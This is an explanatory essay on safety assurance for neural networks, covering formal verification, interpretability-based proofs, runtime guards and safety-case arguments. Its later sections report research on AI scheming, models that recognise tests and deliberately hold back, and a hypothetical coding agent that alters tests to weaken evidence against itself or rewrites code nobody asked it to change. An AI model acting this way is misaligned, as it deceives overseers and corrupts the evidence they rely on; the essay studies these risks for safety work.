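Even with a perfect verification tool, an engineer trying to prove that a detector finds every pedestrian would have to express a precondition such as "the image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. As Aravantinos and Diehl observed about requirements, anyone who could write that down would not need a neural network for the task.

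Precise requirements for perception exist, but they tend to hide the missing specification. Engineers can check Hawkins and colleagues' 10% rule for bounding boxes only where a person has already drawn the smallest box around the object, so the rule cannot be applied to an unlabelled image.

One way round this is to describe images indirectly. For a set of questions in the 2026 competition, researchers trained a network to draw road scenes from five numbers, one giving the distance to the vehicle ahead and four controlling the surroundings. They joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the picture, and asked whether the estimate stays close to the distance used to draw it. The precondition is now a range for each of the five numbers, which is easy to write down. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 questions (8 proved, 12 refuted). However, the proofs cover only pictures that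 the drawing network can produce. It learned from examples, so it probably won't draw a kind of street lighting that was missing from them.

Another set of verification problems does something similar for language. Some involve a small classifier that must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each question in many ways, partly with a language model, and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. The tool then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box in that 30-dimensional space containing all the versions. Across this and a similar classifier for medical questions, the best tools proved 418 of 1,080 such properties and refuted the rest. The box may leave out wordings that nobody generated and include points that don't correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover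 the model that turns sentences into numbers.

For tasks like these, the labelled examples are the specification, so "correct" has a definite meaning only for images that somebody has labelled. This makes both of Kurd and Kelly's obstacles worse.

If internal analysis revealed the full rule that a pedestrian detector follows, for instance that it responds to upright shapes with moving legs, engineers would have no accepted rule to compare it with. For ACAS Xu, they could compare such a rule with the table. For the detector, somebody would have to decide whether a person in a wheelchair, a statue, or a reflection in a shop window should count as a pedestrian, and they might decide this for the first time when they read the explanation.

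The missing specification affects generalisation even more directly. The training labels are the only written standard, and the network that detects people and the one that detects stripes both meet it. When the networks disagree about a person on an unpainted road, neither breaks the specification, because it doesn't cover that image. Better training alone therefore can't remove all unpredictable behaviour outside the data. Part of it arises because nobody has settled what the network should do there, beyond matching what a person would say on looking at the picture.

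Engineers can still write partial requirements and prove those, for example that a small change in brightness never removes a box. This fits Kurd, Kelly and Austin's weaker goal of a "safely mapped" network if the list of properties covers the hazards. But in the ACAS Xu case, people got such properties wrong even for a simple task, and no proof can show that the list is missing a property.

### From a mechanism to a proof

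Where a specification exists, understanding a network can make proofs about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head and only about 8,300 weights. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can also check them all.

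The researchers worked out the mechanism from the weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, so the largest number gets the most attention, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Each consists of a short mathematical argument and a calculation on the weights, and the result of the calculation is guaranteed to be no higher than the network's true accuracy.

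One strategy relies on the head taking a weighted average of what it reads. If no single distracting number can make the network answer wrongly, a mixture of two can't either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million.

| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Proved accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
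|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The last column counts the numbers that the account leaves unexplained, which a proof has to take directly from the network. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that the account fitted better, so the bound also measures how faithful an explanation is.

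The shorter proofs lose accuracy in the same way as the interval calculation for *f*, because they have to assume the worst about whatever the account leaves out. Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices that the network multiplies together, and each error was small. But they couldn't rule out that the errors all push in the same direction, so the proof had to allow for a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

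The bounds are also far too weak for a safety case. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, while the average network makes about 13,000. Even that is an error rate of about eight in 10,000, on a task that a few lines of ordinary code would do perfectly.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the method in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They studied networks that do the remainder arithmetic described in the previous section, here with division by 59, and explained the layer of 512 ReLU units that earlier work had left as a black box. Each unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral that gives the answer. This explanation let the researchers put an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

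Both studies needed people to write a proof strategy for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. At each layer the recipe adds the new error to the error carried over from the layer before:

```
error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error
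```

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 2 in each of 30 layers, an error in the first layer could grow about a billionfold. In tests on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for single layers but none for the whole model. The paper concludes that the method isn't yet practical for large models.

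A more modest approach is to prove something about a mechanism near one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention, for instance by proving that the few tokens a model attends to most stay the same under any small change to its input. That makes a finding about one input more trustworthy, but the guarantee covers only inputs within a fixed distance of that one.

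### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to base the whole safety case for advanced AI on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate those that are uncertain.

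Using a world model is attractive because a safety case needs claims about what happens in the world. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice the ACAS Xu networks give, but not that aircraft following it stay apart. Proving that would require a model of how aircraft move, and good ones exist. People could also read and criticise a world model, which they can't do with a network's weights.

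How far this extends depends on whether anyone can write the world model and the specification for a given task. Even simple physics takes care to model. One set of questions in the 2026 competition asks whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. The two best tools settled all 80 questions and proved stability in 68. But the competition models the drone's motion with another neural network that approximates the equations, so somebody still has to show how closely that network matches the equations, and how closely the equations match a real drone in wind. Proving that a household robot will never injure anyone is much harder. The specification would have to define injury, and the robot would have to recognise people through a camera, which is the same problem as with the pedestrian.

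Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. They argue that avoiding faults altogether requires a strong understanding of a system's context and requirements, and some way to be sure that developers have implemented the requirements correctly. They believe this is currently infeasible for machine learning, so they prefer to surround the network with simpler components that can catch its errors. They also point out that many disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved parts that interacted unexpectedly, often because engineers had drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly. A proof relative to a world model has the same weakness, since it covers only interactions that the model includes.

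This criticism is strongest for general-purpose systems. It is weaker for a controller with a few inputs and well-understood physics, where the three components already exist in rough form and the proofs take seconds.

### What better theorem provers change

AI systems became much better at finding mathematical proofs in 2026, and they can also help with verification. A team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build a verification tool called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, scoring 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 in the main track. It finished ahead of tools that academic groups had developed for years, and it gave no wrong answers.

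Better provers help with finding proofs, which has been a large part of the work. They could write the proof strategies that Gross and colleagues wrote by hand, and try thousands of ways to combine the errors. If they also output proofs that a small, trusted program can check, an assessor wouldn't need to trust the AI that found them. But they can probably shorten the work only so far. A counterexample is a single input, which anyone can check by running the network, but a proof that none exists may be very long. Complexity theorists expect that some true properties of networks have no short proof for even the best prover to find.

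A prover can start work on a mathematical conjecture because it is already a precise statement. "The detector finds every pedestrian" is not precise enough to serve as a specification. An AI system could suggest precise properties to prove, probably more than an engineer would think of. Somebody would still have to judge whether they are the right ones, as Katz and colleagues did when they decided that the 35 ACAS Xu networks were behaving acceptably.

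A developer might instead define "correct" as agreement with a more capable model that labels images on demand. This would give an answer for every image, including the person on the unpainted road. But the more capable model also learned from examples, and nobody has a specification for it either. A proof of agreement would show that the car's detector makes the same mistakes as that model. For perception, engineers who want a proof therefore have to choose a different statement to prove, such as a limit on the car's speed that holds whatever the detector reports.

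## Safety arguments that do not rely on the network being correct

A speed limit is worth proving because it holds however badly the detector performs. Suppose a driverless shuttle takes half a second to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops within

```
distance in metres = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5)
```

A shuttle that needs 30 metres to stop from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs only 5 metres from 5 metres per second (18 km/h). A laser rangefinder can detect a solid object within 5 metres without identifying it. If ordinary software holds the shuttle to the lower speed and brakes whenever the rangefinder detects an obstacle, the shuttle stops for anyone standing in its path, even if the pedestrian-recognition network misses every pedestrian. It can still hit a person who steps out 2 metres ahead, and it will also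 stop for a drifting plastic bag.

The claim that the shuttle stops before it hits anything standing in its path does not refer to the network. It resembles Kurd and Kelly's G5 (no hazardous outputs), applied to the whole vehicle. Engineers can make such claims by restricting the network's role or adding guards around it. Developers of general-purpose models have also argued that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

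### Restricting the network's role

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10 demands, and a SIL 4 function less than once in 10,000. The standard recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. By the rule of three, 30 tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10 demands. Engineers can therefore argue from black-box tests alone at the bottom of SIL 1.

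EASA also sorts aviation AI systems by their relationship with the people who use them. The table lists its four levels and who could catch an error at each.

| Level | What the AI system does | Who could catch an error in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Whoever later uses the information |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The person who decides |
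| 2 | Decides or acts while a person oversees it | The person who oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Other parts of the system |

Aviation uses a separate scale, design assurance levels, to grade how much harm a failure could do. A Level 3 drone that photographs empty fields might do little damage if it failed, while a Level 1 system that advises a pilot about high ground could kill everyone on board if the pilot followed bad advice.

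At Levels 1 and 2, the safety argument needs evidence of how often people reject wrong advice. In the earlier used-car experiment, people overrode at most 40% of the AI's wrong advice. If a network gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and its user rejects 40% of it, the user still acts on dangerous advice about once in 1,700 cases. Pilots have training and other instruments, so they should do better than lay people pricing cars, but a developer who relies on pilots to catch errors has to measure how often they do. EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

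The standard that should settle these restrictions for aviation has not yet been published. The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot, and in August 2025 it still hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

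According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, the first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Engineers must still analyse the function's hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis calls for an assurance level above C. The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting errors. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its performance threshold, which is a much weaker claim than saying it computes the target function.

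According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process rather than the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to show measured properties of each system, such as its expected error and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. EASA worries mainly that the standard will come too late for the agency's own rules.

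Those rules are also unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on EASA's first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. That proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation.

The FAA will at first approve only "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA's first proposal also rules out learning in operation. The network that Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed in 2007 would therefore not qualify, because it would have kept adjusting its rules within fixed bounds. The restriction keeps earlier test results valid. It does not exclude reinforcement learning that ends before the network is installed, and EUROCAE plans to report by mid-2027 on how that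 technique fits ED-324.

Restricting a network's role makes a modest failure rate acceptable, but the network remains as hard to understand as before. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rough figures, moving from assurance level C to level A would take about 1,000 times as many failure-free tests. Regulators also do not relax the requirements just because a network is a small part of a larger system. EASA requires the full rigour of the network's assigned level, and the FAA made no exception for the Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes.

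EASA allows for independent checking in one case, when approved aviation organisations use AI tools for work such as analysing safety data. A tool may need no qualification of its own if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, so the safety argument rests on that verification.

### Checking outputs while the system runs

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on systems that contain neural networks. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance for the network itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Most of the evidence in earlier sections belongs to this perspective. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers rely on the network as little as possible. They assume that it will fail and base the safety argument on simpler components that guard it.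 Engineers did much the same before neural networks, when they had to use bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two perspectives, since some guards need a neural network themselves.

A guard makes the safety argument easier because it checks only the circumstance that has arisen, whereas engineers verifying ordinary software show that a property holds in every circumstance. For example, if a network plans the routes of 50 lorries, a short program can check each plan to confirm that no lorry is overloaded and no driver works too many hours. This check doesn't depend on how the network found the routes or how it would plan them tomorrow.

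Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI to perceive the world or act in it. One example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses the limit. With a suitable margin at the boundary, the aircraft won't stray into an airport's approach path, however badly the network flies. The guard does not prevent collisions inside the block, so those need a separate safety argument.

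Engineers can sometimes redesign the whole system to allow a guard that does not rely on the network being correct. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share the road with pedestrians, but not to run on its own isolated track.

A guard also needs a safe action to take when it finds a fault. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a second way of flying. Each addition makes the system more complicated and can introduce new hazards. For instance, a guard that brakes a car too readily may cause it to be hit from behind.

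### When the network and the guard fail together

Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses a dangerous output once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand about once in a million. In general,

```
P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(guard misses, given that the network failed)
```

The second factor can be much larger than one in 1,000. Low sun may dazzle the cameras of both the network and the guard, or both may have been trained on photographs with no wheelchairs. If a tenth of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the guard, the combined failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. The table assumes that the guard still misses one in 1,000 of the remaining failures.

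| Share of network failures that also blind the guard | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 500,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| All | 1,000 demands |

Engineers would need a very large number of test demands to show which row applies. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the network's failures, they need to see it catch about 3,000 failures without missing any. Because the network fails once in 1,000 demands, that takes about 3 million demands, the same number as testing the complete system directly for a failure rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with voting between separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can still justify modest confidence that failures are independent. For example, 300 failures, all caught, from about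 300,000 demands would support a combined rate of about one in 100,000.

Engineers can multiply the figures without assuming independent failures if the guard is simple enough that it could have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby set out the reasoning in 2012. Suppose analysis of the guard's design has given engineers 99.9% confidence that it is perfect, meaning that it never misses. The system can fail only if the network fails and the guard is imperfect. Whether the guard is perfect depends only on its design, so a difficult image that makes the network fail can't make the guard less likely to be perfect. If the network fails on at most one in 1,000 demands, the chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most one in 1,000 times one in 1,000, or one in a million.

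The 99.9% has to come from the kind of design evidence that exists for ordinary critical software. The airspace guard could plausibly reach 99.9%, but a second network that looks for pedestrians could not, because engineers already know that it makes some mistakes.

### Guards that need to see

For a self-driving car, engineers can write and verify a rule such as "never drive faster than you can stop". To apply it, the guard needs the positions of other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the domain model, which describes how things move and brake, from the local model, which is the car's current picture of its surroundings. People can write and check the domain model, but the local model usually comes from neural networks.

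If the detector misses a child, the child is absent from the local model, and the guard finds nothing wrong with the car's speed. The guard's code may be flawless and its proof valid, but it is checking the car's actions against an incorrect model. With the detector that learned to respond to stripes, the local model would show an empty road wherever somebody crossed on unpainted tarmac. A guard that depends on perception therefore faces both of the obstacles it was supposed to avoid, because its safety depends on how a network generalises and nobody can explain the network well enough to say where it will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety layers for cars, which check planned movements against the same local model that the main system uses.

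Separate sensors help only if the software combines their data well. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now have better ways of combining sensors, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

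A guard without AI could brake for whatever is in front. American rules will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. A US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead deals with only some of these. The guard also makes the car drive less well even when nothing is wrong, because the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might set off the emergency brake.

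Bloomfield and Rushby propose resolving this dilemma with several layers of protection, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings the plant back when it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to the highest standard. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In a car, a second AI system concerned only with safety could serve as the limitation system, with conventional emergency braking as a backup.

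Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box in the road and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would register an unknown obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer would also register only an unknown obstacle, but it could change lanes early enough to avoid the stop. If it handles nine out of ten such cases, emergency stops fall from one every 100 hours to one every 1,000 hours. Because the safety claim still rests on the emergency brake, an error in the nine-in-ten estimate would annoy passengers rather than kill them, so engineers need only modest evidence for the middle layer.

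| Design | What the safety argument rests on | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | The network | Not assured |
| Network, plus a rule-checker that uses the same perception | The perception network | Not assured |
| Two different perception systems feeding one local model, plus a rule-checker | The two systems making different mistakes | Weakly assured |
| Network, plus a conventional emergency backup | The backup | Assured, but the backup may be crude |
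| Two perception systems, a rule-checker and a backup | The backup, which the other layers make less busy | Assured |

The word "assured" in the last two rows covers only the hazards that the backup can handle. To cover more hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD (miniature operating domain). For example, radar with emergency braking would suit dense traffic, and conventional cameras with speed control would suit motorways. Another component would recognise the conditions and choose the backup, a task they think may be simple enough to do without AI. This selector would also be critical, so its developers would have to show that it recognises the conditions correctly in weather and on roads that they did not test.

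One proposal is for perception to check itself, in a way modelled on a theory of how people see. The car uses its local model to predict what the sensors will report next. If the prediction and the report differ greatly, a slower process looks for an explanation. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been tracking suddenly disappears, the slower process might infer that a white truck, invisible against the clouds, has moved in front of it. The car can then slow down or change lanes. This check needs no labelled images, which aren't available on the road. But it can't reveal an object that the car has never detected and that hides nothing the car was tracking.

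### Guarding a general-purpose model

To design guards, engineers need a list of things to guard against. They can derive one for a braking system from what it does and where people use it. A general-purpose language model has no specific function from which to derive such a list, since users may ask it for anything. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and to analyse each product that contains a model instead of the model alone. A medical advice service, for instance, does not need to help anyone write hacking software, so its developers can block such requests outside the model.

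They argue that a product built mainly from a language model cannot perform dependably without external checks. Training suppresses harmful and useless outputs only imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects and each one is rare. A test of a few thousand prompts would find few of them. Ordinary software can check some kinds of output, such as a lorry timetable or a mathematical proof in a suitable format. For most other outputs, the checker will probably also be an AI model. Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so the calculation for a network and its guard applies here too.

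Correct outputs can also be dangerous. A model that gives a criminal good advice on committing a crime has done what the user wanted. Proving that the model computes the right function would not rule out this kind of harm, so developers have looked for a claim about what the model is able to do.

### Arguing that the model cannot do it

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for safety cases about advanced AI, in which inability was one of the main types of argument. The UK's AI Security Institute later built templates on it. In outline, an inability argument has four steps:

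1. To cause a particular harm, a model would need certain abilities.
2. If the model had these abilities, certain tests would reveal them.
3. The tests did not reveal them.
4. The model therefore cannot cause the harm.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives an example concerning scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. They reasoned that to scheme successfully, a model must be able to get around oversight and to reason about itself and its situation. They devised five tests of the first ability and 11 of the second. They consider a model that fails these tests almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level of either ability.

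This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know what the model's goals are or how it reaches its answers. A missing ability is also easier to test for than a rare failure. A person who can't read Greek will fail nearly every Greek test, so the first few tests are enough to show it.

However, "nearly every" may not be enough when so many people use these models. If a model fails a task in all of 300 attempts, the rule of three puts its success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At a million attempts a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 successes. Developers can account for this by testing the model on tasks much easier than the harm itself, so that it would pass the tests well before it became dangerous. They have to judge how much easier the tasks should be.

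The second step implicitly assumes that a model which fails with the testers' prompts, tools and time limits would also fail with others. Users may give it better tools or find a prompt that draws out an ability the testers missed. A model that recognises a test may also hold back. This is less of a problem for models that lack the abilities being tested, because deliberately failing a test requires some awareness of one's situation. The tests are therefore least reliable for the first model that acquires the abilities, which is the one they are meant to catch.

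The first step requires an explanation of how a scheming model would proceed, which nobody has. Phuong and colleagues had to reason about this because current methods cannot read it from the weights. A model may do the same thing in a way they did not expect. For instance, the Claude model added 36 and 59 without carrying the one. An examiner who believed that addition requires carrying would have found no sign of it and concluded that the model could not add.

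The conclusion applies only to one version of a model, with the tools it had in the tests, so each new model has to be tested again. Newer models also tend to be better at recognising tests, an ability closely related to those the DeepMind case requires models to lack. Once a model passes the tests by demonstrating those abilities, the developer has to drop the argument, even if nothing has gone wrong.

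The developer must then find a different argument. It could try to show that outside measures would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm, though these guards may again share the model's blind spots. It could also try to show that the model would not attempt harm. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a training method had reduced scheming in their tests from over 10% of cases to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but applying it to real use assumes that the model behaves there as it did in the tests.

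The argument is harder still for a company that buys access to a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to let an AI coding agent write the software for its products, and the risk is that the agent schemes. Barrett and colleagues chose this risk partly because the DeepMind case could form part of RobotCorp's own argument. One of them had led a review, published in April 2026, of that case.

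RobotCorp's safety argument includes a claim about taking the agent out of service. Barrett and colleagues examine three challenges to its timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the growth of the agent's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already released in products. The last is especially hard to address because switching off the agent does not affect robots already running its code. They also found that an attack on the infrastructure used for assurance could lead to harm. For example, a coding agent that can change the tests could weaken the evidence against itself. In their view, customers such as RobotCorp would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, but developers do not currently provide them.

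### What safety engineers object to

The leading developers nonetheless now include safety cases when they describe their precautions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI introduced them in 2026, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this work with established practice in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their main objection is that the published arguments start too late. A developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it is therefore safe to release. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. A safety case should run from the start of development until the developer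 takes the system out of use, and it should record each hazard and what was done about it.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that scale, and who decides.

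Conventional risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, also has difficulties here. If the harm is human extinction, the severity is effectively infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an unacceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But it is hard to say what cost would be disproportionate for a catastrophe on that scale.

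Clymer and colleagues had said that their framework focused on decisions to deploy a model and that others could adapt it to training. This explains the narrow scope, but doesn't answer the point that decisions made in training affect whether the model is safe to release. OpenAI reviews a model before staff use it, which is earlier than release but still after the model exists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, by contrast thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the developer has already decided to do.

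Their comparison with aerospace is convincing about record-keeping but less so about evidence. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker spar strengthens a wing, but nobody can calculate how much a change in the training data reduces the chance of scheming. Feakins and colleagues sketch a better argument, with goals for development, deployment and the period after release. Their evidence for those goals comes from existing AI safety research, including tests, fine-tuning methods and internal analysis, which have the limits described earlier. Starting the argument earlier would still give an assessor information that final test results can't, such as which hazards the developer looked for and which warnings it ignored.

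### Documenting what the decision-maker does not understand

A safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case is no longer reliable evidence of understanding, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write coherent-looking documents about things no person understands. They propose that decision-makers document their understanding separately, in two parts.

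The first document, the Understanding Basis, justifies the understanding on which the decision rests. It has to show that the argument is consistent, that facts support it, that it agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't, and that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. Barrett and colleagues take the idea of a useful simplification from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls it a felicitous falsehood. For example, treating the Earth as flat does no harm when planning a house, but it would send an airline's aircraft the wrong way.

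One such simplification is that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Under the proposal, the developer would have to write this down and explain why it is close enough to the truth for this model and this use. The developer would have to do the same for the claim that scheming requires these abilities. A rough justification might be enough for a model that drafts advertisements. For an agent that writes the software of a robot working beside people, the assessor could ask how far behaviour would have to differ from the tests before the safety argument failed.

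In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the person who signs claims to understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision, and why the decision takes the form it does. The signer has to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, a decision-maker at RobotCorp might write that they do not know why the agent sometimes rewrites code that nobody asked it to change, and would then have to say why they approve the agent anyway.

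Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp by playing the roles themselves. Gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument, so the method did more than describe an existing decision. They also applied it to the much more uncertain argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and concluded that finding an inability to understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful. They have not yet tried their tests of understanding on a decision-maker, so nobody knows whether the tests would distinguish a person who understands a model from one who has only learned to talk about it.
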